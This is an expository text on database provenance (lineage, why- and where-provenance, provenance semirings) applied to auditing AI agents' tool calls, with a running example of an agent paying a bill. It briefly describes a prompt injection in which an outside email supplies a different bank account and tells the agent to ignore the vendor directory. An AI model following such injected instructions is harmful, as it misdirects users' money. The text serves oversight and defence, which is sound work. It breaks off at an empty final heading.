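# Data provenance for overseeing the tool use of AI agents

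## Tool-using agents and the questions their records must answer

Data provenance is a record of which inputs produced a result and how. In the art world, "provenance" means a work's ownership history. Database researchers adopted the word in the late 1990s, as Glavic recounts in *Data Provenance* (2021), and later gave it exact definitions. They can compute which stored rows a given line of a query's result depended on.

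The same problem is harder for AI agents. An agent is a language model with software around it that carries out actions, so the model's output can send an email, change a file or pay a bill. A payment by an agent depends on things the agent has read, much as a query result depends on stored rows. But nobody can inspect a language model to find that dependency the way they could inspect a query. Overseers usually have a log of events in time order, which is a poor guide to what an action depended on.

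### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. Its context is all the text it receives for one output.

The harness is an ordinary program around the model that supplies the rest of the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines the harness more strictly. The program has to run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model a way to perceive and change something outside itself, manage what enters and leaves the context, and contain at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys instructions.

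The model acts through tools, which are functions such as a database lookup or a bank transfer. A tool call is a request by the model, with arguments, that the harness run one of these functions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual round trip:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a description of the available tools.
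2. The model puts out either a final answer or one or more tool calls, each with the name of a tool and its arguments.
3. The harness runs the function.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops requesting calls.

The model never receives or runs the function's code. The application decides whether a requested call goes ahead, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), so ordinary code can normally intervene between the request and the action. Exceptions include tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, where the developer's program typically gets no information about what ran until the response comes back.

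Costa and colleagues also describe how the conversation reaches the model. The harness keeps it as a list of messages, each with a role that shows its source (the developer's standing instructions, the user, the model or a tool), and turns the list into a single string of text on every pass.

In Claude Code, a programming agent, that string includes the conversation so far, the contents of files, the output of commands and standing instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Retrieved documents, meaning text from a search or a file read, arrive as tool results. Stored memory is text that the agent saved in an earlier session. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. The harness also adds its own text, such as the reminders listed in Anthropic's glossary, which Claude Code inserts when,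 for instance, a file has changed on disk since the agent read it. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may lose detailed instructions from early on. After that, the early messages can affect the model's output only through what the summary kept.

The harness is well placed to keep records because it assembles the context and handles most of the calls. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a text file.

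A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to change what the agent does. It can work because the model receives the outsider's text and the user's request in the same context and may follow either.

### Tables and queries

A relational database stores data in tables. A table is a set of rows, each with one value for every named column. A query is a function that takes the database's tables and returns a new table, the result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) builds queries from a few operations. Some only filter rows, drop columns or rename columns. The two that combine tables matter most for provenance.

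A join pairs rows from two tables when they have the same values in the columns the tables share. If one table lists vendors with their bank accounts and another lists vendors with the amounts they are owed, joining them on the vendor's name puts the vendor, account and amount in one row. Each combined row depends on both original rows, so removing either one removes it.

A union combines two tables with the same columns into one and keeps a single copy of any duplicate. Either of the duplicated rows is enough to produce that copy. Glavic gives the example of a query that returns the names of all students and teachers who drink more than one cup of coffee a day. A student and a teacher who are both called Peter qualify, but the name appears only once in the result. If someone deletes the student's row, the name stays in the result. To predict the effect of a deletion, one must therefore know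 both that the result depends on the two rows and that they are alternatives.

A query is monotone if adding rows to the database never removes an answer. In symbols, q is monotone if q(D) ⊆ q(D′) whenever D ⊆ D′, where D and D′ are states of the database. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the theorem that queries made of joins and simple equality conditions are monotone, and so are unions of such queries. For example, a query for all vendors with an unpaid bill can be monotone if the database has a table of unpaid bills. Adding the condition that the vendor has no payment stop makes the query non-monotone, because a new row in the table of payment stops can remove a vendor from the result.

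### The payment example

A user asks an agent to pay Acme's bill (input u). The agent looks up Acme in the company's vendor directory (v), opens an internal invoice (i) and then an email from outside the company (e), and calls pay(account, amount). This example has two versions.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| u, the user's request | Pay Acme's bill | Pay Acme's bill |
| v, the row in the vendor directory | Acme, account 4471 | Acme, account 4471 |
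| i, the internal invoice | Acme, $1,200 | Acme, $1,200 |
| e, the outside email | Acme, $1,200 | Acme, $1,200, account 9083 |
| The call | pay(4471, 1200) | pay(9083, 1200) |

In version A the account comes from v, and i and e each state the same amount. If a database query had produced the call, it would look like this, with each input as a row in a table of its own:

Requests ⋈ Directory ⋈ (Invoices ∪ Emails)

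The sign ⋈ stands for a join and ∪ for a union. The request supplies the vendor's name, the directory supplies the account for that vendor, and the invoice and the email are alternative sources for the amount. The payment needs both u and v, and at least one of i and e. The query is monotone.

In version B the account comes from e. The agent still read the directory, and 4471 was in its context when it made the call, but neither argument came from the directory. The amount appears in both i and e, as before. Version B could be legitimate, since Acme may really have changed banks. It could also be an attack, either a simple lie about the account number or a prompt injection that tells the agent to disregard the directory.

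A real agent has a model in place of the query above, and that model output pay(4471, 1200) after receiving four pieces of text. The example stipulates the dependencies so that we can check whether a method records them correctly.

### Three questions and a log

An overseer who has to look into the payment afterwards will want to know what the call depended on. If one of the inputs turns out to be bad, she has to work out what to undo. If money is missing, somebody will ask who or what was at fault.

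Her log has the same five entries in the same order for both versions: request, directory row, invoice, email, payment. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), a paper on the security of long agent runs, turns such a log into a graph with an edge from each event to the next. These edges record only the order of events. In both versions, the last edge runs from the email to the payment. If the agent had opened the email before the invoice, the last edge would run from the invoice to the payment, but the account number would still have come from the same source.

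With the full text of the log, the overseer can learn more by searching it for the arguments of the call. In version B she finds 9083 only in the email, which is good evidence that the number came from there. That evidence comes from the contents of the entries, since their order shows only that nothing later than the payment can have influenced it. But 1,200 appears in both i and e, and she can't tell from the matches whether the payment needed both or would have gone through with either. The search also misses the request u, which contains neither number, even though there would have been no payment without it.

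In longer runs, a call may reuse a result from many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated, as *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) observes. Logs rarely contain an explicit link between a result and the call that used it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues marked up ten runs by hand and identified 234 such links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to version B. A log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, without showing whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The paper proposes a graph with typed links for the different ways one item can bear on another. Database theory has several answers of its own, which differ in how much they record about the way inputs were combined.

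Suppose the company learns that e was forged and must decide what to undo. In version A the payment can stand, because the directory supplied the account and the invoice is enough to support the amount. In version B the company has to get its money back and correct any later steps that relied on the payment, such as a ledger entry that marks the bill as settled. Suppose instead that e was honest, Acme had changed banks, and the directory row v was out of date. Then version A sent the money to the wrong account, and version B's payment is correct. If the record shows only the order of events, the only safe rule is to undo everything that happened after the bad input came in. That rule reverses the payment in all four cases, including the two in which it was correct.

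Ordinary databases have the same gap. Glavic imagines a bank's database administrator, Bob, whose two accounts are overdrawn. Bob runs a statement that adds $10,000 to each of them, and to hide this he selects them by state, age and balance instead of by his social security number. A second statement recovers the $20,000 by taking a small amount from every account at the bank. The audit log records the full text of both statements, the time and Bob's name, but not the rows that each statement changed, so the purpose of the first statement and the way to reverse it are far from obvious.

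Even a correct list of what to undo may be hard to act on. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the old contents, but Anthropic warns that snapshots can't reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and outside services, which would include bank transfers.

Fault is even harder to establish. In version B, the candidates include whoever wrote the email, the model, which output the email's account number although the directory's was also in its context, and the developers, whose harness lets an outside email supply a bank account. The log shows that the email came before the payment, which is consistent with any of them being at fault. To blame the email, the overseer has to claim that the money would have gone to 4471 without it, and a log can't show what would have happened. Wang and colleagues make this point about messages produced by agents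 that work in teams. They want such claims reported as inferences and checked by running the agent again or by human annotation. Their caution seems right for a single agent too, because models make mistakes even when every input is trustworthy, as Costa and colleagues note. A payment that went wrong after a suspicious email might therefore have gone wrong without it.

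## Lineage, why-provenance and where-provenance

If a database query had produced the payment, the overseer could work out from the query's text what each result depended on, instead of guessing from a log. Database researchers have defined "depended on" precisely in several ways. The oldest is lineage, which is a single set of input rows and came out of work on data warehouses at Stanford University. Senellart (2017), in *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*, credits Buneman, Khanna and Tan with the next two, why-provenance and where-provenance. Why-provenance is a collection of sets of rows, where each set was enough to produce the result. Where-provenance is the set of places from which the query copied a value.

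### Lineage

A data warehouse stores the results of queries over data gathered from several sources. In *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, Cui and Widom wanted to let an analyst who notices an interesting or suspicious result "drill through" to the source rows behind it. Their example query lists promising industries, meaning those with at least one stock that last closed above its average purchase price and has a price-earnings ratio below 40. The entry "computer" traces back to four rows, all about a stock called BBB: one with its latest price, one with its earnings and two with purchases. None of the rows about CCC, another computer stock in the data, contributed to the entry.

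Cui and Widom first define lineage for a single operation. Suppose the operation Op takes tables T₁, …, Tₘ and t is a row of its result. The lineage of t consists of the largest subsets T₁*, …, Tₘ* of those tables that meet two conditions:

1. Op(T₁*, …, Tₘ*) = {t}.
2. For every row r in any Tᵢ*, the result is still non-empty if {r} replaces Tᵢ*.

Under condition 1, the chosen rows produce t and nothing else. Condition 2 removes rows that contribute nothing, such as those a filter rejects. Taking the largest subsets ensures that no contributing row is left out. For a query with several operations, the definition applies to one operation at a time, working backwards from t. An input row contributes to t if it contributes to an intermediate row that contributes to t.

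Cheney and colleagues restate this as a rule for each operation, so that a program can build up the lineage as the query runs:

- A selection keeps the rows that meet some condition. Each surviving row keeps its lineage.
- A projection drops columns. Rows that become identical merge into one, whose lineage is the union of theirs.
- In a union of two tables, a row that occurs in both gets the lineages of both copies.
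- In a join, a combined row gets the lineages of the two rows that formed it.

The query for version A was Requests ⋈ Directory ⋈ (Invoices ∪ Emails). The invoice and the email both give Acme and $1,200, so the union merges them into one row with lineage {i, e}. The joins add u and v, so the lineage becomes {u, v, i, e}. A final projection drops the vendor's name and keeps the call's two arguments, without changing the lineage.

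Version B needs a different query, because its account comes from the email. Writing π for a projection, with the columns it keeps in brackets, the query is:

Requests ⋈ π[vendor, account](Emails) ⋈ (Invoices ∪ π[vendor, amount](Emails))

Its lineage is {u, i, e}. This does not include the directory row v, although the agent read it before paying. The lineage is already an improvement on the log, which had the same five entries for both versions.

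Lineage has a serious gap, however, because union and join both pool the lineages of their rows, and the pooled set doesn't show whether the query needed both i and e or whether they were alternatives. If the company had a stricter policy and paid only when the invoice and the email agreed on the amount, the query would be Requests ⋈ Directory ⋈ Invoices ⋈ Emails, and the lineage of the payment would again be {u, v, i, e}. But if the email turned out to be forged, the payment under the strict query would no longer be supported, while version A's payment would still be supported by the invoice.

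Cui and Widom's definition also covers some non-monotone operations, whose lineage can be very large. The lineage of a sum or an average is every row that went into it. A difference returns the rows of one table that are absent from another, and the lineage of each returned row is that row plus the whole other table. If a query subtracts vendors with a payment stop from all vendors, Acme's lineage includes every payment stop on file, even though none of them concerns Acme. Each of those rows meets both conditions, because subtracting it leaves Acme in the result.

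A program can work out lineage after a query has run. For a query made of selections, projections and joins, it runs the query again without the final projection, keeps only the rows whose values match the result in question, and splits them back into their source tables. For the strict query, that means joining the four tables and keeping the rows with account 4471 and amount 1,200. Cheney and colleagues call this the lazy approach. An eager system carries the provenance as extra data while the query runs, which takes time and storage on every run. The lazy approach adds no work until somebody asks for the lineage, but it needs the original data. If someone had deleted the email before the trace, a lazy trace of the payment would be incomplete.

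### Witnesses and why-provenance

A witness is a set of input rows that is enough by itself to produce the result. In symbols, the set of all witnesses for a row t in the result of a query Q on a database D is

Wit(Q, D, t) = {J ⊆ D : t ∈ Q(J)}.

Anyone can test whether a set is a witness by running the query on that set alone. The witnesses for version A's payment are {u, v, i}, {u, v, e} and {u, v, i, e}. If the query is monotone, a witness is still a witness after irrelevant rows are added, so the full list soon grows too long to be useful. With 20 unrelated rows in the database, version A's payment would have 3 × 2²⁰ witnesses, more than three million.

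Why-provenance avoids this by including only the witnesses that the query itself puts together. The rules resemble those for lineage, but they work on collections of sets:

- A row r in an input table has the why-provenance {{r}}, a collection with one witness.
- A selection changes nothing for the rows it keeps.
- When a projection merges several rows, the new row gets all of their witnesses.
- A union does the same for a row that occurs in both tables: Why(Q₁ ∪ Q₂) = Why(Q₁) ∪ Why(Q₂).
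- A join combines every witness from one side with every witness from the other: Why(Q₁ ⋈ Q₂) = {J ∪ K : J ∈ Why(Q₁), K ∈ Why(Q₂)}.

A union can add sets to the why-provenance, and a join can make those sets larger. In version A, the merged row for the amount has the why-provenance {{i}, {e}}. Joining it with the rows whose why-provenance is {{u}} and {{v}} gives {{u, v, i}, {u, v, e}}. The set {u, v, i, e} is also a witness, but it isn't in the why-provenance because the query takes the amount from one source at a time. For the strict query, that set is the only witness. Why-provenance therefore distinguishes the two policies that have the same lineage.

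In version B, the email supplies the account, so the join combines {{u}}, {{e}} and {{i}, {e}} into {{u, e, i}, {u, e}}. The account comes from the email in both witnesses. The amount comes from the invoice in {u, e, i} and from the email in {u, e}.

Cheney and colleagues prove that the union of all the witnesses in the why-provenance is the lineage. The why-provenance cannot always be recovered from the lineage, as the strict query shows. Many writers nevertheless use the two terms interchangeably. For example, Chomicki's lecture slides, *Data Integration*, give "lineage" as another name for why-provenance.

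A witness is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a witness. Both witnesses in version A's why-provenance are minimal. In version B only {u, e} is, because {u, e, i} still produces the payment without the invoice. Cheney and colleagues prove that, for the monotone queries they consider, every witness contains one from the why-provenance. One can therefore find the minimal witnesses by discarding each set in the why-provenance that contains another, without searching every subset of the database.

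Minimal witnesses also determine which deletions would make a result disappear, since each minimal witness has to lose at least one row. In version A, the payment disappears if one deletes u, or v, or both i and e. In version B, deleting either u or e is enough, and deleting i has no effect even though i is in the lineage. Researchers have studied how to choose among such deletions, since some do more damage than others. Deleting v, for example, would also remove any other payment that relied on that directory row.

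Version B's query can use the email twice, once for the account and once for the amount, but {u, e} lists it only once. Provenance polynomials record how many times each input is used. An overseer also cannot tell from {u, e} which of the two inputs supplied the account number.

### Where-provenance

The where-provenance of a single value in the result is the set of input locations from which the query copied it. A location is one cell of a table, written as a row and a column, such as v.account.

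Selection does not change these sets. Projection discards the sets for the columns it drops, and if rows merge, it combines their sets column by column. Union also combines sets column by column when a row occurs in both tables. In a join, a column that belongs to only one table keeps its locations, while a column that the tables share gets the locations from both. A value that comes from the query itself, such as a constant, has an empty where-provenance.

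| Argument of the call | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| account | v.account | e.account |
| amount | i.amount, e.amount | i.amount, e.amount |

The account number now has a definite source in each version. In the previous section, the overseer found 9083 by searching the log for matching text. Where-provenance gives the same answer here, but with better justification, because it traces how the query copied the value. If an unrelated row also contained 9083, a text search would return that row and where-provenance would not.

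But where-provenance contains almost nothing about why the payment was made. The user's request u is in every witness in both versions, and the payment would not have been made without it. It is absent from the table above because the query copied neither argument from it. While the query is running, u appears among the sources of the name "Acme", but the last projection drops that column. Like lineage, where-provenance also fails to distinguish sources that are alternatives from sources that are needed together. Under the strict query the amount would have the same two locations, i.amount and e.amount, although that query needs both the invoice and the email.

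Cheney and colleagues prove that every location in the where-provenance lies in some row of the lineage. So if a row is outside the lineage, the query copied nothing from it into the result. But a row can be in the lineage even if the query copied nothing from it, as with u, so an overseer who looked only at where-provenance could wrongly conclude that the agent had paid a bill nobody asked it to pay.

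### Equivalent queries with different provenance

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database. Database systems often replace a query with an equivalent one that runs faster, and two programmers may write the same request differently. For the most part, provenance depends on which of the equivalent queries is run.

Cheney and colleagues use a table R with columns A and B and three rows, here called r₁ = (1, 2), r₂ = (1, 3) and r₃ = (4, 2). The query Q simply returns R. The query Q′ joins R with a second copy of itself wherever the values in column A agree, and then keeps only the columns of the first copy. Since each row agrees with itself, Q′ also returns exactly R. But r₁ can pair with r₂ as well as with itself, and that changes the provenance of the result (1, 2):

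| Provenance of the result (1, 2) | Under Q | Under Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {r₁} | {r₁, r₂} |
| Why-provenance | {{r₁}} | {{r₁}, {r₁, r₂}} |
| Minimal witnesses | {{r₁}} | {{r₁}} |
| Where-provenance of the value 1 | r₁.A | r₁.A, r₂.A |

The payment query behaves in the same way. Suppose a programmer adds a branch to version A's query for the case in which the invoice and the email agree, by taking its union with the strict query. The original query already pays in that case, so the branch never changes a payment, but it adds {u, v, i, e} to the why-provenance. The minimal witnesses are still {u, v, i} and {u, v, e}.

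Equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses, because minimal witnesses depend only on which sets of rows produce the result, and this is the same for equivalent queries. Similarly, Senellart notes that two queries are equivalent exactly when they have the same Boolean provenance on every database. Boolean provenance is a function that returns, for each choice of input rows to keep, whether the result is still present. Lineage and why-provenance, however, depend on how a particular query computes its result.

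Which is better depends on what the overseer wants to know. Minimal witnesses leave out the invoice in version B, although the query can take the amount from it. That is right if she wants to know which documents were necessary for the payment, but wrong if she wants to know which documents the query used, and she can't recover the lineage from the minimal witnesses. But she can in principle find minimal witnesses by experiment, without reading the query, which makes them the most natural candidate to try on a language model.

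The way a programmer writes a join can matter even more for where-provenance. In SQL, the usual database query language, the programmer has to name the column a value comes from. The vendor's name is in both the request and the directory, and the join guarantees that the two are equal, so either column will do. But if the company requires the payee's name to come from the user's request, a query that takes the name from the request would pass and one that takes it from the directory would fail, though both always lead to the same payments.

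DBNotes, a system that lets people attach notes to cells and carries the notes along with copied values, has an option that avoids this by combining the where-provenance from all equivalent forms of a query. There are infinitely many such forms, but only finitely many differ in where-provenance, so the computation can finish. The resulting list of sources is longer. In the example with R, the value 2 in the result (1, 2) gets r₃.B as a second source because another equivalent query joins the rows on column B, even though neither Q nor Q′ copied that 2 from there. An investigator would probably prefer the where-provenance of the query that ran, while the combined version suits someone who writes a general rule and doesn't want it to depend on how programmers happen to write their queries.

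### What an overseer could learn about the payment

If the agent were one of these queries and the company learned that the email e was forged, the overseer could first find every payment whose lineage includes e. If the queries are monotone, she could ignore the other payments, because the rows in each one's lineage are enough to produce it without e. She would then not have to reverse everything that happened after the email arrived. But her list would still include both version A and version B.

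She could then look for a witness without e. Version A has {u, v, i}, so that payment can stand, but version B has none. Where-provenance would help her decide what to do about version B's payment. The account number came from e.account, so the money has gone to an account whose only source is the forged email, and she has to recover all of it. If the forged email had supplied only the amount, the money would have gone to Acme, and she might need to recover only an overpayment.

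If instead the directory row v were out of date, she would find v in both of version A's witnesses and v.account as the source of the account number. Version B's payment doesn't have v in its lineage, so she could leave that payment alone.

All of this depends on her finding out separately that e was forged or v out of date. The provenance would be the same if Acme had honestly announced a new bank account. She can predict from the witnesses only whether this payment would disappear without e, not what would have happened in its place. For a query, she can find that out by deleting e and running the query again. Version B's query would then return nothing, because it takes account numbers only from emails. The agent in the example had also read the directory, so without the email it might have paid 4471.

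## Provenance polynomials and semirings

The definitions of lineage and why-provenance each have one rule for rows that merge and one for rows that join. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) noticed that databases with duplicate rows, uncertain rows or probabilities also need these two kinds of rule. They replaced all of these rules with a single calculation that gives each result a polynomial. They suggested the name how-provenance because the polynomial records how the query combined its inputs.

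### Annotated rows

Suppose every row in a database has an annotation, such as a count, a trust score or a secrecy level, and let K be the set of possible annotations. Two operations on K produce the annotations of a query's result. Addition is for alternatives, where either input is enough, and multiplication is for joint use. K also contains a 0, for rows that are absent, and a 1, for rows that are always available. The rules are:

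- A union adds the annotations of the two copies of a row: (R₁ ∪ R₂)(t) = R₁(t) + R₂(t).
- A projection adds the annotations of all the rows that merge into one.
- A join multiplies the annotations of the two rows it combines.
- A selection multiplies a row's annotation by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't.
- Renaming a column changes no annotations.

In the payment example, let each input's annotation be its own letter. In version A, the union of the invoice and the email gives i + e, and the joins multiply this by u and v:

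u · v · (i + e) = uvi + uve

In version B, the account comes from the email, so e takes the place of v:

u · e · (i + e) = uei + ue²

Multiplying out the brackets is only legitimate if K obeys the distributive law. K has to obey several other laws as well, and Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, match each of them to a fact about queries:

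| Law | Fact about queries |
|---|---|
| a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c and a + b = b + a | The order of unions doesn't matter |
| a + 0 = a | A union with an empty table changes nothing |
| a · (b · c) = (a · b) · c and a · b = b · a | The order of joins doesn't matter |
| a · 1 = a | A join with a neutral table (one row, no columns) changes nothing |
| a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c | Joining a table with a union is the same as joining it with each part and then taking the union |
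| a · 0 = 0 | A join with an empty table is empty |

A set with two operations that obey these laws is a commutative semiring. Database systems rely on the facts in the right-hand column when they rearrange a query to run faster. If one of the laws failed, a payment's trust score could depend on the order in which the system joined the tables. Green and colleagues prove that the usual identities for these queries hold on annotated tables exactly when K is a commutative semiring.

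The list does not include a + a = a or a · a = a. Both laws fail in a database that counts duplicates, since the union of a table with itself has twice as many rows. Without them, queries that are equivalent on ordinary tables can have different polynomials. In the earlier example with the table R, Q gives the row (1, 2) the polynomial r₁, while Q′, which joins R with itself, gives it r₁² + r₁r₂.

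### What a polynomial records

A provenance polynomial has one variable for each input row and natural numbers as coefficients. Each monomial shows the rows used in a derivation, which is one way the query can produce the result. An exponent shows how many times the derivation uses a row, and the coefficient shows how many derivations use those rows that many times. One result in Green and colleagues' paper has the polynomial 2s² + rs. Two of its three derivations use row s twice, and the third uses rows r and s once each.

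The payment therefore has two derivations in each version. In version B, the exponent in ue² shows that one derivation uses the email twice, which the witness {u, e} does not show.

The older kinds of provenance result from discarding part of the information in a provenance polynomial. *Provenance for Database Transformations* (Tannen, 2010) arranges them in a hierarchy with the polynomials at the top. Dropping the coefficients and exponents gives the why-provenance. Then removing every monomial that contains another, using the rule a + ab = a, leaves only the minimal witnesses. Putting all the variables into a single set gives the lineage.

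| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | uvi + uve | uei + ue² |
| Why-provenance | uvi + uve | uei + ue |
| Minimal witnesses | uvi + uve | ue |
| Lineage | {u, v, i, e} | {u, e, i} |

Each step down the table is itself a change of semiring. For why-provenance and lineage, the earlier rule for unions is the addition and the earlier rule for joins is the multiplication. In the case of lineage, the two are the same operation. (Lineage also needs a special element for absent rows. Otherwise a join with an absent row would keep the other row's lineage, when it should produce nothing.)

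Where-provenance is not in the hierarchy. Senellart explains that no semiring can reproduce it, because it belongs to single values and a join affects it differently from the simpler operations that make up the join. Tannen gets close by giving individual cells their own variables, but then equal values with different variables no longer merge. In version A, the amounts from the invoice and the email would produce two separate results unless both cells had the same variable.

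### One polynomial, many questions

The variables can stay abstract until somebody needs an answer. Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the finished polynomial gives the same annotation as running the query on rows that had those values from the start. In symbols,

q(R) = Evalᵥ(q(R̄)).

Here R̄ is the table R with a separate variable on each row, v assigns each variable a value in K, and Evalᵥ substitutes those values and does the additions and multiplications in K. The theorem holds for every commutative semiring K and every query built from the operations above.

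The proof relies on these operations combining annotations only by adding and multiplying them. Substituting values into P + Q gives the value of P plus the value of Q, and likewise for P · Q. One can therefore substitute before or after any single operation, and so before or after the whole query, with the same result. The paper includes a check with the polynomial 2r² + rs. If the table contains five copies of row r and one of row s, the polynomial gives 2 × 25 + 5 × 1 = 55 copies, which matches a direct count.

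Suppose the payment's inputs have trust scores u = v = 1, i = 0.9 and e = 0.2. Multiplication is the minimum, because a derivation is as trustworthy as its least trusted input, and addition is the maximum, because a payment is as trustworthy as its most trustworthy derivation.

| Question | Addition | Multiplication | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the payment exist? | or | and | yes | yes |
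| How many derivations does it have? | + | × | 2 | 2 |
| How far can one trust it? | maximum | minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The trust scores come from these calculations:

- Version A: max(min(1, 1, 0.9), min(1, 1, 0.2)) = max(0.9, 0.2) = 0.9
- Version B: max(min(1, 0.2, 0.9), min(1, 0.2, 0.2)) = max(0.2, 0.2) = 0.2

In version A the untrusted email does no harm, because the invoice supports the same payment without it. In version B every derivation contains e, so a trusted invoice can't raise the score. The first two questions have the same answers for both versions when all the inputs are present. But if the table of emails held two copies of the message, so that e = 2, version A would have 1 + 2 = 3 derivations and version B would have 2 + 4 = 6.

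Other operations are possible. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (2017) multiplies confidence scores when inputs are used together and keeps the maximum for alternatives. Version A would still score 0.9, but version B would drop to max(0.18, 0.04) = 0.18. The 0.04 comes from squaring e, which treats the two uses of the email as separate risks. That seems wrong for forgery, since a forged email is forged both times the query uses it. Taking the minimum instead of multiplying avoids this problem, because min(e, e) = e.

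Secrecy levels also form a semiring. The levels run from public through confidential, secret and top secret to "never available". Inputs used together take the highest of their levels, and a result with alternative derivations takes the lowest of theirs. Suppose the request and the email are public, the directory row is confidential and the invoice is secret. The derivation uvi then requires secret clearance, but uve requires only confidential, so someone with confidential clearance may see version A's payment. Version B's payment is public because ue² uses only public inputs.

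The theorem lets an overseer postpone decisions about trust. She can evaluate the stored polynomial after the payment, once she knows how far to trust the email, and a colleague can evaluate the same polynomial with different scores. Later queries can also build on the polynomial. If one joins the payment with an open bill b to mark the bill as settled, the new ledger entry's polynomial is b times the payment's. For version B, that is buei + bue².

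### The contrast with taint marking

Taint marking, a common technique in computer security, marks data from untrusted sources and copies the mark to anything a program computes from that data. In both versions of the example, the email is in the payment's lineage, so both payments get the mark.

In semiring terms, taint marking treats alternatives as joint use. If both operations took the minimum, version A would score min(1, 1, 0.9, 0.2) = 0.2, the same as version B. Tannen says that tracking only joint use is "basically like keeping a log", and gives trust as the reason to track alternatives too.

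The mark would be right for the strict query, which requires the invoice and the email to agree. Its polynomial is uvie and its trust score is 0.2. So the overseer can clear version A only if she knows that the query treats the invoice and the email as alternatives. Taint marking only requires knowing that the email was among the inputs. If that is all she knows, a mark on the payment is the most she can justify, and the score of 0.9 would be a guess.

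Each result also has its own score. If the email had named $12,000 instead of $1,200, version A's query would have returned two rows, pay(4471, 1200) with uvi and pay(4471, 12000) with uve. They would score 0.9 and 0.2, so the invoice would not support the larger payment.

### Recursive queries

A recursive query uses its own results as inputs. Datalog is a language for writing such queries as rules. Suppose the overseer has a table of transfers and wants to know which accounts can pass money to which others, directly or through intermediaries. One rule adds the sender and recipient of each transfer to the results as a pair, and another combines two pairs into a new one when the first ends at the account where the second starts.

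If an account has a transfer to itself, with annotation t, the second rule can use that transfer any number of times. The provenance x of the answer "this account to itself" satisfies x = t + x², and the solution is an infinite sum:

x = t + t² + 2t³ + 5t⁴ + 14t⁵ + …

Such a sum is a formal power series. Green and colleagues extend the evaluation theorem to power series, for semirings in which these infinite sums have a value. There are infinitely many derivations here, but the trust score is t, because the minimum of any number of copies of t is t. More generally, Tannen points out that finitely many monomials are enough in any semiring where a + ab = a. This includes the semirings for trust and secrecy, where a longer derivation that uses all the inputs of a shorter one never improves the result.

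A record of one agent run doesn't need power series, even though the agent works in a loop, because each step depends only on earlier steps and the run ends.

### Difference and absent rows

The rules so far cover only monotone queries. If the company won't pay a vendor that has a payment stop, Version A's query has to subtract a table of stops from the directory, and the semiring needs a matching operation. Geerts and Poggi proposed one called monus, written ⊖. Here a ≤ b means that adding something to a gives b, and a ⊖ b is the smallest c such that a ≤ b + c. For counts, monus is subtraction that stops at zero, and for true and false it is "a and not b".

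If s is the annotation of a payment stop for Acme, the payment's annotation becomes u · (v ⊖ s) · (i + e). Monus can give surprising results for trust scores, where a ⊖ b is a if a is greater than b and 0 otherwise. With v = 1 and s = 0.5, v ⊖ s is 1, so the payment stop has no effect and version A keeps its score of 0.9, even though an overseer would probably want to hold that payment.

The usual laws fail as well. Amsterdamer and colleagues list five laws for difference that hold both for ordinary tables and for tables with duplicates. One of them is a · (b − c) = a · b − a · c. In the semirings they consider, the other four leave monus as the only possible operation, so if monus breaks this law, no other definition can satisfy all five. It does break it for secrecy levels. Let the request be top secret, the directory row secret and the payment stop top secret:

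- u · (v ⊖ s): v ⊖ s is secret, because v is less restricted than s. Multiplying by u gives top secret.
- (u · v) ⊖ (u · s): both products are top secret, and subtracting one from the other gives "never available".

Two ways of writing the same query thus give different answers about whether anybody may see the payment. Amsterdamer and colleagues avoid this by annotating each row with the set of clearances that let a reader see it, though this makes the annotations larger. The directory row has {secret, top secret}, while the request and the stop each have {top secret}. Both ways of writing the query then give the empty set, which is right because a reader with top secret clearance can see the payment stop and a reader with secret clearance can't see the request.

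The monus on polynomials subtracts coefficients one monomial at a time. Since v contains no s to cancel, v ⊖ s is just v, and the payment stop disappears from the record. Setting v = s = 1 in this result gives 1, whereas setting them before subtracting gives 1 ⊖ 1 = 0, so the evaluation theorem no longer holds. *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) describes the remedy, which is to leave ⊖ in the stored expression and evaluate it only after choosing a semiring.

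The 2011 paper mistakenly lists polynomials and why-provenance among the semirings that satisfy the distributive law for difference. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, show that neither does, with proofs checked in the proof language Lean. For polynomials, the law fails when a = x + 1, b = x and c = 1, because a · (b ⊖ c) is x² + x but (a · b) ⊖ (a · c) is x².

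None of this helps when a result depends on a missing row. If the company has no payment stop on file for Acme, s is 0 and the payment's annotation is again uvi + uve, which doesn't show that the payment depended on the absence of a stop. Senellart describes a logical framework that pairs every variable with a second one for the absence of the same fact, so "no stop for Acme" could appear in a monomial like any other input. In 2017 Tannen still considered it unclear how to track negative information.

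### Totals and conditions on totals

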